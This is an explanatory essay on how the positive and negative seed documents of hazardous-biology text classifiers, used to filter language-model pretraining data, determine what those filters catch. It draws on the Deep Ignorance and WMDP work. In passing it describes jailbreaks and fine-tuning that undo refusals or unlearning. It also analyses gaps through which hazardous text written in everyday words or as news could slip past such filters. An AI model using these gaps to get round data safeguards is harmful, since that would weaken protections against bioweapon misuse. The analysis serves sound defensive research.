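# How seed documents shape what a hazardous-text classifier learns

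## What a hazardous-text classifier is and how it learns from examples

A hazardous-text classifier (hazard classifier for short) is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a text is to contain hazardous knowledge, such as technical detail that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers of large language models run these classifiers over their training data. A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, so a developer who does not want the model to know about a subject can remove the documents that teach it. A filter is the whole procedure that removes documents, and a hazard classifier may be one stage of it.

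The builders of a hazardous-text classifier gather example documents, label each one hazardous or harmless, and train the model to tell the two groups apart, instead of writing rules by hand. These labelled documents, called the seed set, may number a few hundred thousand, while the classifier will go on to process hundreds of millions. If the seeds are a skewed selection, the classifier can learn to detect something other than hazard.

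### Why developers filter training data

The alternative is to train on everything and restrain the finished model. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tried "unlearning" methods, which alter a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Both are fairly easy to defeat. Users get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of texts) can bring back what unlearning had suppressed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

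The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can modify it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods of making such models resist tampering fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. They instead filtered out the unwanted knowledge from the start. In EleutherAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, they reason that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it is ignorant of the subject. However, they report that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

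Companies also filter their training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, says that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that it reused the filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the companies that mention filtering gives precise details of what they removed or how. Their own study, a collaboration of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives these details, including the number of seed documents of each kind, which makes it the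 best case for tracing the effects of a seed set.

### From document to decision

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the simplest procedure, scoring every document in a pretraining collection for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold, and a higher one removes fewer documents. The collection that the finished filter runs on is called the target corpus. Rathi and Radford's classifier instead scores each token (a word or part of a word), so they can keep a document and hide only the harmful parts.

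O'Brien and colleagues had 409,935,485 documents in their main corpus, so they needed a method that took less compute than running a neural network on every document. The first stage of their two-stage filter checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms. To make the list, Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted candidate terms from a forget corpus (biology papers that other researchers had collected for making models lose knowledge), and the team kept only terms for which those papers accounted for at least 40% of the occurrences. A document with fewer than two of the terms passes without further checks. In the main corpus, 91.58% of documents passed this way, as did 90.64% in a smaller and more scientific mixture that the team used for the last phase of training.

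The rest, roughly 34.5 million documents in the main corpus, can go on to the hazard classifier. This is a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model (395 million parameters) better suited to classifying text than generating it. It takes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. A long document therefore has more chances to be flagged than a short one. Building both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model. For some models, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list caught. The filter still depends on seed documents in that case, because the keywords also came from them.

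### Learning from two piles

Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned general patterns of language. ModernBERT learned these by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. The network turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and the builder of a classifier adds a small final layer that turns those numbers into a single score *s* between 0 and 1.

The model then trains on the seed documents. Those labelled hazardous are positives, and those labelled harmless are negatives. In the usual training procedure, a document with score *s* gets a penalty of −log *s* if it is a positive and −log(1 − *s*) if it is a negative. A positive that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 gets 2.3. After each batch of documents, the procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted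 all the parameters, used batches of 64, and stopped after one pass through their 198,184 training documents, which comes to about 3,100 adjustments.

Hazard enters this procedure only through the labels. The penalty falls whenever the scores separate the two piles, so the classifier can learn any feature that separates them, even one unrelated to hazard.

Suppose a school kitchen wants a program that finds recipes with nuts on a large cooking website. A volunteer copies 500 nut recipes from a baking book as positive examples and 500 nut-free recipes from a soup book as negatives. Nearly all the positives contain the phrase "preheat the oven" and hardly any of the negatives do, so a model trained on these examples can classify almost all of them correctly by looking for that phrase. It does well when she tests it on other recipes from the same two books, but on the website it flags a nut-free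 sponge cake and misses a peanut sauce.

The oven is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the seed set but doesn't cause a recipe to contain nuts. The difference between her two books and the website is a distribution shift. Her test could not have exposed the fault because the test recipes contained the same accidental correlation that the model had learned.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) offers an explanation for why the model would not learn about almonds as well. During training, the model first uses the spurious feature to classify most of the examples correctly and with confidence. The penalty on those examples is then close to zero, so they do little to move the parameters towards the features that matter. The model fits the few examples on which the shortcut fails (such as a peanut soup among the positives) one by one, in a way that does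 not carry over to new texts. Such a classifier can do well on data like its seeds and fail badly on data that differs even slightly.

Statistics alone cannot show which words are shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, calls a label *y* and an attribute *a* spuriously correlated when P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Both "almond" and "preheat" meet that condition. Telling them apart takes knowledge about cooking, which labeled examples do not contain unless someone has chosen them so that the two words sometimes appear separately.

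Builders can also change the training method. Rathi and Radford kept their network fixed and trained only a simple final layer on top of it, partly because earlier research suggested that this makes a classifier less prone to spurious correlations than adjusting every parameter. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose link to the label holds steady across several groups of examples. It rejected the shortcuts they had set up, though features that carried real meaning needed careful tuning of the technique's penalty. The technique also depends on the seed documents, since it needs groups of examples between which a shortcut's link to the label varies.

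An experiment at Anthropic illustrates the gap between test documents and the text a classifier is meant to filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to compare their classifiers, so they had a language model write some, both harmful and harmless. A large model working from written instructions scored best on these, with 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they had the large model double-check the small one's decisions on real pretraining text, the language model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the harmful test questions than one trained without any filter. They suggested, but did not test, that this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones. O'Brien and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own seed corpus, which consists almost entirely of scientific papers. They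 warn that a classifier trained on it may struggle with news articles or lecture transcripts.

### Precision, recall and the rarity of hazardous text

Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter flags for removal. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags. F1, the measure that Chen and colleagues used, combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

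Lowering the classifier's threshold can only raise recall, but it usually reduces precision. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 score on documents held out from the corpus they planned to filter. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs very low because they preferred removing too much text to removing too little.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list has 98.21% recall, 44.02% precision and an F1 of 60.8% on labelled documents. These figures are for the keyword list alone, before ModernBERT reviews any documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a rival approach, mistakenly quotes the 44% precision and 98% recall as the performance of the study's hazardous-biology classifier.

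The keyword list's 44% precision also depends a good deal on the choice of test documents. The same list reached 58.28% on a set without web pages. The team then added web pages that Llama had labelled, all of which the list had already caught. Every harmless page among them therefore counted as a false positive, which lowered precision by 14 points.

The proportion of hazardous documents in a collection, its base rate, can move precision much further than that. In the training seeds of the running case 67,517 documents out of 198,184 are positive, or 34%. On the web hazardous text is rare, though nobody has a good count. Assume, for illustration only, that 1 web document in 1,000 is hazardous. Take a classifier with 98% recall, about what the keyword list managed, and assume a false-positive rate of 5%. Run it over a million documents with the seed set's proportions and then over a million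 from the web:

| Per million documents | Seed proportions (34% hazardous) | Web (assumed 0.1% hazardous) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 341,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous documents caught | 334,000 | 980 |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | 33,000 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 91% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

The classifier and its error rates are the same in both columns, but in the second it removes about 51 harmless documents for every hazardous one it catches. With base rate π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision equals π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*). When π is tiny, harmless documents so outnumber hazardous ones that precision depends mostly on *f*. To reach even 50% precision on the assumed web, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

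The assumed 5% is plausible, since the real keyword list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus. If 1 in 1,000 documents in the corpus was hazardous, the list's precision would have been about 1.2% even if it had missed none of them.

Scores need a similar correction when the share of hazardous documents changes. Suppose the classifier's scores are accurate as probabilities on the seeds, a third of which are hazardous, so that half of the seeds scoring 0.5 are hazardous. If only the base rate is different on the assumed web, then by Bayes' rule about 1 in 500 documents with that score there is hazardous.

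O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the complete filter's precision on its target corpus, because they would have had to label a great many documents. At the assumed rate, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 hazardous ones. They instead read a few of the removed documents from each source and judged that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. For example, the two-stage filter removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the Covid-19 pandemic had cut short.

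## Positive seeds: what the label "hazardous" records

A classifier learns what counts as hazardous from its positive examples, but builders rarely have documents that an expert has read and judged dangerous. They usually rely on proxy labels, which record something easier to observe than hazard, such as whether a page contains certain words or which collection it came from.

Proxy labels tend to mix up three kinds of document. A hazardous document contains text that would itself help a reader do serious harm, such as a working protocol for making a dangerous pathogen. A document about a hazardous subject may offer no such help. A history of smallpox, for example, does not make its readers better able to spread the disease. A document from a source associated with hazard may not even discuss the subject. A virology journal that publishes a few worrying experiments also publishes obituaries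 and corrections to authors' names. The Wikipedia article on the basketball tournament, which O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed, was at most about a hazardous subject.

Proxy labels cause a different problem from ordinary labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators mark hazardous documents as positive 90% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time, regardless of the documents' other features. For any text *x*, the probability of a positive label is then 0.1 + 0.8 × P(hazardous | *x*). This rises with P(hazardous | *x*), so with enough labelled documents, a classifier trained on these labels will still rank documents correctly by how likely they are to be hazardous.

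When a proxy determines the labels, the error rates depend on the text. If every virology paper in a collection is labeled positive, a harmless virology paper's chance of a positive label rises from 10% to 100%. If every news report in the seed set is labeled negative, a hazardous news report's chance of a positive label falls from 90% to 0%. The classifier then learns to score the harmless paper above the hazardous report, and adding more seeds from the same sources reinforces this error.

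Builders accept proxies partly because reading is slow. At half an hour a paper, an expert would need about 12,000 hours, or six working years, to read the 24,453 biology papers from which O'Brien and colleagues drew their keywords. A well-sorted collection of dangerous documents is also dangerous itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who collected those papers, chose not to build a dataset of sensitive information because it would make malicious people more capable.

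### Collecting positives from the scientific literature

Expert reading comes closest to recording hazard, provided the experts are looking for hazard. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead used expert reading to map research that alters what pathogens can do. Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen better at causing disease, and loss-of-function experiments make it worse at it.

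Their experts picked out papers that fitted the definition, and the team trained a classifier on them. The team ran it on PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts, and it found about 7,000 likely matches published between 2000 and mid-2022. The experts then analysed a representative sample of 488.

A positive label in this collection means that a study changed a pathogen, whether the pathogen gained or lost function. Nearly twice as many studies produced a loss of function as a gain. About 24% of the papers were directly concerned with developing vaccines, rising to 35% among those that only weakened a pathogen. In the sample of 488, 58% of the papers dealt with pathogens that US guidance assigns to the second of four biosafety levels, meant for agents of moderate risk, and fewer than 1% with pathogens at the fourth. Schuerger and colleagues were trying to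 inform regulation, and they stress that risk varies considerably between studies. Using their collection as positives for a hazard classifier would teach it that a weakened vaccine strain is as hazardous as a strengthened virus.

Even this fairly technical definition is not applied consistently. In their background chapter, Schuerger and colleagues include changes in a pathogen's resistance to drugs and immune defences, but their description of the method lists virulence, pathogenicity, transmissibility, infectivity and host range, and omits drug resistance. They seem to have applied the broader list, because one of their examples of gain-of-function work is a herpes virus that researchers grew until it resisted an antiviral drug.

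Keyword queries are much cheaper than experts. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the biology server bioRxiv for agent names, techniques and policy terms drawn from US and international control lists. They found 2,361 matches. A match shows only that a term occurs in the title or abstract. Sharma and colleagues expected some matches to be papers such as historical studies of disease that mention anthrax, and expected to miss papers that put a relevant idea in other words.

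Sharma and colleagues then sorted the matches by policy category, which governments use to decide which experiments need oversight. In the United States, "dual use research of concern" covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce something others could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. A second category covers pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, twelve from these policies and five of their own. They flagged the 232 preprints whose average score over three runs reached 3 on at least one criterion. If they had used the keyword matches as positives without this step, more than three quarters of that sample would have fallen below their threshold on every criterion.

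A policy category records whether research belongs under oversight, which is different from whether a text teaches anything dangerous. One criterion requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people. A worked example in the instructions to GPT-4.1 gives a bird flu paper 5 out of 5 on this criterion because of the virus and its record of human cases, and that score alone would be enough to flag the paper. The model is also instructed to count indirect evidence, such as the use of an animal typically chosen for studying airborne spread, even if the abstract doesn't mention airborne spread.

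Policy definitions can also be too narrow. A US National Institutes of Health definition that Schuerger and colleagues quote excludes natural pathogens from the "enhanced" category regardless of their pandemic potential. A seed set that followed this definition would have no positive examples about a deadly virus in its natural form.

The criteria closest to hazard were among the hardest to apply consistently. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.67. GPT-4.1 reached 0.78 on which pathogen a paper involved, but only 0.40 on whether it gave details relevant to turning an agent into a weapon and 0.33 on whether it gave routes for making or acquiring one. Details of how to modify an agent were an exception, at 0.73.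 Alpha also tends to be low when very few documents meet a criterion. Still, it seems easier to agree on what a paper is about than on what it would enable someone to do, which is much of the appeal of proxy labels.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could use their pipeline to choose which documents to remove from training data. They have not checked its flags against human experts' judgments on a large scale. They also gave the model only titles and abstracts, which seldom contain the laboratory detail that would make a paper hazardous, whereas a filter would remove the whole paper.

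### How Li and colleagues made the WMDP corpora

The biology papers behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter were a by-product of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues built it to measure how much hazardous knowledge a language model has and to test methods for removing that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants first worked out the steps an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions an attacker might face in the process.

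The word "proxy" in the name refers to the questions. Li and colleagues did not want to publish anything dangerous, so they asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of dangerous knowledge. They sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, which a model should keep. The middle is expert-level virology, which the questions test. The highest is material that would directly help someone build a weapon, and Li and colleagues hoped that a model that had lost the middle level would be unable to reach it. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers advised on compliance with US export controls.

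For their unlearning tests, Li and colleagues made a forget corpus for biology and another for cybersecurity, along with retain corpora of material that the model should keep. In their main text they describe the biology forget corpus as PubMed papers "used to generate questions", but in their appendix on the corpora they say only that it "includes" such papers. The appendix is probably more accurate, because the corpus has 24,453 papers, or about 19 for every biology question. They don't say how many papers the question-writers used, and they don't match papers to questions in the appendix. A positive label from this corpus therefore means roughly that a question-writer used the paper, or that it resembles papers a question-writer used.

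That description does not include a step in which someone reads a paper and judges whether it is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues call the scientific documents in their classifier's seed set "expert-labeled", which, for papers from this corpus, seems to mean that experts decided what the exam would be about. However, they say openly that the filter is meant to find "biothreat proxy knowledge", and they describe the benchmark's content as harmless in itself.

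The exam's topics give some idea of what the positives contain. The biology questions include 228 on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this work has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they included it because they think wide public access to the details would do little good and could do harm. That may be sensible, but it probably means that a good deal of ordinary medical research carries a positive label.

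Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment fits this picture. They used the forget corpora to make Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, unlearn hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. On an unrelated general exam, its accuracy in college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, but in virology it fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. The model had lost introductory virology along with the expert kind. Li and colleagues attribute this to the text they used to show the model what to keep, which came from Wikipedia and could not show which parts of biology to keep. The forget corpus could not show this either, because its label does not separate hazardous virology from the rest.

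For the cybersecurity corpus, they instead searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation, for about twenty phrases such as "red team", "network sniffing" and "evading detection". Then they had Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from Mistral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 9. They instructed Mixtral to look for procedural knowledge, details or code that would let a user carry out an attack, and not to count textbooks, licences or general information about attacks that lacked enough detail to act on.

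These instructions come much closer to the definition of a hazardous document than anything in the biology procedure. They asked Mixtral to assess what each passage would enable a reader to do, and explicitly distinguished that from the passage's topic. The label still records one model's judgment of passages that contained the search phrases. The search could not find attack methods described in other terms or published outside GitHub.

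### Whether the corpora contain the exam's answers

If a positive label means "used by a question-writer", the corpus should contain the answers to the questions. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the most informative words in a forget corpus, so it can only remove knowledge that the corpus contains. The method reduced accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and Hu and colleagues suspected that the corpus did not cover what the questions ask.

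After common words and words shorter than seven characters were removed from the correct answer to each question, at least one remaining word appeared somewhere in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

They then looked at the first five cybersecurity matches, and four were coincidences. The word "special", from an answer about passwords, had matched "Specially" in a document about a phone's graphics memory. The word "address", from a question about protecting a program's memory, had matched a passage about the hardware addresses of network devices. The one genuine match was a command for a hacking tool, which appeared in the corpus with one setting and in the question with another.

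From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One in five of 46.1% is 9%, slightly below their range, and five examples are too few to establish a rate. If they had been a random sample, the true share of genuine matches could lie anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, which would put the share of questions that the corpus covers between almost none and a third. The 46.1% also isn't quite the upper bound that Hu and colleagues call it, because their test could not find an answer made up entirely of short words even if the corpus stated it.

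The biology figure is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of the matches. They searched 24,453 papers for biology and about 1,000 documents for cybersecurity, so chance matches were much more likely in biology. For example, the seven-letter word "protein" must appear in most of the papers. A corpus of the question-writers' sources would give a figure like 92.9%, but any large collection of virology papers might too. Running the same test on an equally large collection of unrelated biology papers would show whether 92.9% is unusually high, but Hu and colleagues report no such comparison.

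Hu and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that the benchmark wrongly assumes models learned the hazardous knowledge from the forget corpus. Li and colleagues claimed less. They wanted a corpus that approximates the benchmark and methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge using a limited sample of it, so the corpus did not need to contain every answer.

A seed document's label can reflect how hazardous the text is while having little to do with the exam, or the reverse. Mixtral rated the cybersecurity passages for whether they would help an attacker, and few of them seem to contain exam answers. The biology papers are directly linked to the exam, but Li and colleagues describe no check of how dangerous they are. Even Mixtral's rating let in some harmless material. One of the five matched documents explains how to study a router's software for security research, a workflow that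 Hu and colleagues call benign.

### Two hard cases

Two invented documents show how these labels can differ. The first is a paper in which a team weakens a virus to make a live vaccine, and it belongs to the WMDP biology forget corpus. The second is a newspaper report on a foiled plot. It mentions, in two plain sentences, a simple way the plotter had found to get around a safety check, which a reader with bad intentions could use.

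| How the builder chooses positives | What the label records | The vaccine paper | The news report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read each document for hazard | A judgement about this text | Depends on the methods it describes | Positive |
| Experts read for altered pathogens, as for Schuerger and colleagues | That a study changed a pathogen | Positive | Outside the collection |
| Keyword query | That certain terms occur | Probably positive | Negative if it uses everyday words |
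| Policy category | That the research needs oversight | Depends on the virus and the experiment | Not research, so no category applies |
| Link to an exam question, as for Li and colleagues | That a question-writer used it or something like it | Positive | Outside the collection |

The vaccine paper is hard to classify, even for an expert. Schuerger and colleagues point out that researchers use the same techniques to weaken and strengthen pathogens, and often cannot predict which result they will get. One expert might call the paper hazardous because of its methods, while another might call it harmless because the team made a vaccine. The label from the forget corpus does not depend on either opinion, and would be positive even if the paper only reported how well the finished vaccine protected pigs.

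An expert would have much less trouble with the news report, but every cheaper method is likely to miss it. Li and colleagues had such material in mind when they wrote the exam. They drew on public online information about past bioweapons and bioterrorism, and they say that some other topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could find through routine online sources. But all the papers in the forget corpus come from PubMed, so the positives include this knowledge only as scientists write about it.

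In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the report might never reach the classifier, because it may not contain two terms from their keyword list, which came from the same papers. The list includes "pathogen", but a journalist may well write "germ" or "bug". If the keyword stage doesn't flag the report, changing the classifier's threshold can't catch it.

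## Negative seeds: how they decide where the boundary falls

A classifier cannot learn where the boundary falls from positive examples alone. If every seed document were hazardous, it could bring its training loss almost to zero by giving every text a score of 1. It has to learn to distinguish hazardous documents from harmless ones, so what it detects depends as much on the negatives as on the positives. Changing the negatives while keeping the same positives produces a different classifier.

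### The score that training aims at

Consider all the seeds of one kind, such as papers on flu vaccines, and suppose that a share *q* of them are positives. If the classifier gives them all the score *s*, their average penalty is −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* = *q*. The ideal score for a kind of text is therefore the share of positives among the seeds of that kind. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of the two piles:

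*s*(*x*) = π*p*₊(*x*) ÷ (π*p*₊(*x*) + (1 − π)*p*₋(*x*))

Here *x* is a kind of text, *s*(*x*) is its ideal score, and π is the share of positives in the whole seed set. *p*₊(*x*) and *p*₋(*x*) are the proportions of the positives and of the negatives that are of kind *x*. Hazard does not appear in the formula. A real network only approximates this score, because it has a limited number of examples and may be unable to tell some kinds of text apart.

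Suppose a builder has equal numbers of positives and negatives, so π is 0.5. The positives came from a proxy label, and 30% of them are hazardous papers while 70% are ordinary virology, such as studies of how colds spread in schools. The negatives are about cookery, law and football. Since none of them is about viruses, *p*₋ is 0 for ordinary virology, which scores 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0) = 1, the same as hazardous papers.

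Now the builder replaces a fifth of the negatives with ordinary virology papers. The score for ordinary virology falls to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78. Hazardous papers still score 1, because no negative resembles them. The threshold then makes a difference that it could not make before:

| Threshold | No virology among the negatives | Virology as 20% of the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Removes hazardous papers and ordinary virology | Removes hazardous papers and ordinary virology |
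| 0.9 | Removes hazardous papers and ordinary virology | Removes hazardous papers only |

If the negatives include no virology, no threshold can separate hazardous virology papers from ordinary ones. If ordinary virology makes up 20% of the negatives, any threshold above 0.78 can. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the ordinary papers only if they made up more than 70% of the negatives. These figures assume that the network can distinguish hazardous papers from ordinary ones. If it can only detect that a paper is about viruses, both kinds get the same score, 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 0.83, and any threshold removes all of them or none.

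The topics of the negatives matter more than their number. If the builder doubles the negatives without changing the mix, π falls to 1/3 and the score for ordinary virology drops from 0.78 to 0.64. But the odds, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), halve for every kind of text, so the ranking stays the same, and raising the threshold would have the same effect. Adding negatives of a new kind can change the ranking, which moving the threshold cannot do.

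O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105. For a kind of text to have an ideal score below that, the seed set must contain more than 94 negatives of that kind for every positive. In the invented example, ordinary virology would score 0.41 even if it made up all the negatives, so this threshold would still remove it. A very low threshold undoes much of the benefit of well-chosen negatives. Even so, in the scientific mixture used for the last phase of training, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had caught, which must have looked overwhelmingly like the negatives. The list alone would have removed 9.36% of the mixture, and the two stages together removed 4.96%.

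### Random, distant and near negatives

A random negative is a document that the builder draws at random from the target corpus. A distant negative comes from an unrelated field, such as contract law. A near negative is a harmless document that closely resembles the positives in subject or form, such as a paper on the side effects of a smallpox vaccine.

Random negatives resemble the text the classifier will be used on, but very few lie near the boundary. If 1 web page in 1,000 were about ordinary virology, 50,000 random pages would include about 50 such pages. In the example above, the score for ordinary virology would then be 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.001), or 0.999. A large network might also memorise those 50 pages.

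Distant negatives, such as documents on contract law, are safe to label without reading because hardly any would help someone make a weapon. But they add little in a two-stage filter, where the keyword list clears nearly all such documents, so the classifier seldom sees one.

Near negatives can lower the classifier's score for ordinary virology, but they take the most work to collect. The more closely a document resembles the positives, the more likely it is to be hazardous itself, so someone has to check it.

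Of the 130,667 negatives in O'Brien and colleagues' training set, 59,041 came from collections that Li and colleagues had published, and most of those are general biology papers. Another 18,575 are rewritten versions of such papers. The remaining 53,051 are web pages that Llama judged harmless. The keyword list had flagged all of these pages, so they are much more like the documents the classifier has to judge than random pages would be. Llama judged about 89% of the flagged pages harmless. The harmless pages are near negatives in vocabulary, though not always in subject, since a page can contain two terms from the list without being about viruses.

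### Hazardous documents among the negatives

A builder who uses random web pages or unread virology papers as negatives will probably include some hazardous ones. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data, because the builder has a set of known positives and a set that nobody has labelled.

The effect of hazardous documents hidden among the negatives is milder than it sounds if they are like the labelled ones. Suppose all the positives are hazardous, the positive and negative sets are the same size, and a share α of the negatives are hazardous documents of the same sort. The highest score an ideal classifier can give any text is then 1 ÷ (1 + α). If 1 in 1,000 of the negatives is hazardous, the maximum is 0.999. If 1 in 5 is, the maximum is 0.83, and a threshold of 0.9 removes nothing.

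The ranking stays the same, however. If *p*₀ is how common a kind of text is among the truly harmless documents, then *p*₋ = α*p*₊ + (1 − α)*p*₀, and dividing by *p*₊ gives *p*₋ ÷ *p*₊ = α + (1 − α)*p*₀ ÷ *p*₊. This ratio rises and falls with *p*₀ ÷ *p*₊, which would determine the ranking if the negatives were clean. So the builder only has to lower the threshold.

A builder who knows α can also correct the training penalty. The builder first totals the penalty as if every unlabelled document were harmless, then uses the positives to estimate how much of that total came from hidden hazardous documents, and subtracts that amount. But nobody has a good estimate of α for hazardous text on the web.

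Both remedies fail when the hidden documents differ from the labelled ones. If the unlabelled pile contains a few reports like the invented newspaper report on the foiled plot, and the positives are all journal articles, the ideal score for such reports is 0, so the classifier learns to let this kind of hazardous text through. If the seed set contained no such reports, the formula would be undefined for them (0 ÷ 0) and the classifier would have to extrapolate from other texts.

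Hidden positives also distort test results. If a test set contains hazardous documents labeled harmless, the classifier's score falls when it flags them and rises when it misses them.

### The biology retain corpus

Li and colleagues guarded against hidden positives when they assembled their retain corpus for biology, which contains 66,360 general biology papers from PubMed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they left out the papers in the forget corpus and used keywords to exclude the topics of the exam's biosecurity questions. Excluding whole topics has a serious drawback, because it also removes harmless papers about them.

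The list of excluded keywords is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exclusion removed. The exam's topics include virology with possible harmful uses, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence) and viral vectors. A keyword search broad enough to exclude all of these would probably also exclude much of ordinary virology and much of gene therapy.

Among scientific papers, this exclusion empties the region where the boundary is hardest to place. The first column of the worked example shows this case, with *p*₋ at 0 and ordinary virology scoring 1. If the exclusion worked as intended, each excluded keyword became a perfect predictor of the label, because no retain paper contains it. A classifier can then tell the forget papers from the retain papers by topic alone, without learning what distinguishes dangerous virology from other virology.

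The exclusion made more sense for unlearning, the corpus's purpose, because retain text that overlaps with the forget text can reteach the model what it has just lost. Li and colleagues ended up using Wikipedia text instead of the biology retain corpus, because their method worked better when the retain text was quite different in content from the forget text. They published the biology corpus in the hope that later methods could make better use of it.

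A hazard classifier can learn some virology from its negatives without harm, because nobody will ask it questions about biology. When O'Brien and colleagues reused the two corpora to train a filter, the reason for keeping them far apart no longer applied, but the gap between them remained.

Their web pages fill some of the gap, since the keyword list had flagged all of them and some must discuss viruses. But web pages are a poor substitute for papers. The scientific mixture includes about 31 million documents from a collection of academic papers, and an ordinary virology paper in that collection resembles many of the positive seeds but few of the negative ones.

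The team's tests of what the finished models still knew could not have revealed a loss here. The team used two subsets of a general exam, one without any biology and one with only high-school and college biology. They left virology out of both because it overlaps with the biosecurity questions.

### Hacking text with a harmless label

O'Brien and colleagues also used the cybersecurity forget corpus as negatives, along with similar collections on economics, physics, chemistry and law. Mixtral had selected the cybersecurity passages for their usefulness to an attacker. They are arguably the most hazardous documents that Li and colleagues collected, but the biology classifier's seed set labels them harmless.

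The filter is supposed to find biological knowledge, so "harmless" in its seed set means outside the biological hazard, and hacking passages can serve as negatives. They are useful because writing about computer attacks borrows a lot of vocabulary from disease. Li and colleagues, for example, list a payload and an infection mechanism among the components of a cyberweapon. A classifier that never saw such text among the negatives could easily take "virus", "infection" and "host" as signs of hazardous biology. Including hacking passages forces it to learn more specific signs.

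But the hacking guides among the negatives may also teach the classifier to give lower scores to text that addresses a reader who intends harm. Such guides often do this, while the positives are mostly scientific papers, which rarely do. The biology exam has a category on expanding access to pathogens, which includes ways around export controls and the screening of DNA orders. A web page on that subject might well read more like a guide to evading detection than a journal article. If the seeds written in this manner included 1,000 negatives and 10 positives, the ideal score based on the manner alone would be 10 ÷ 1,010, or 0.0099, just under the real threshold.

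I would expect the actual effect to be small.

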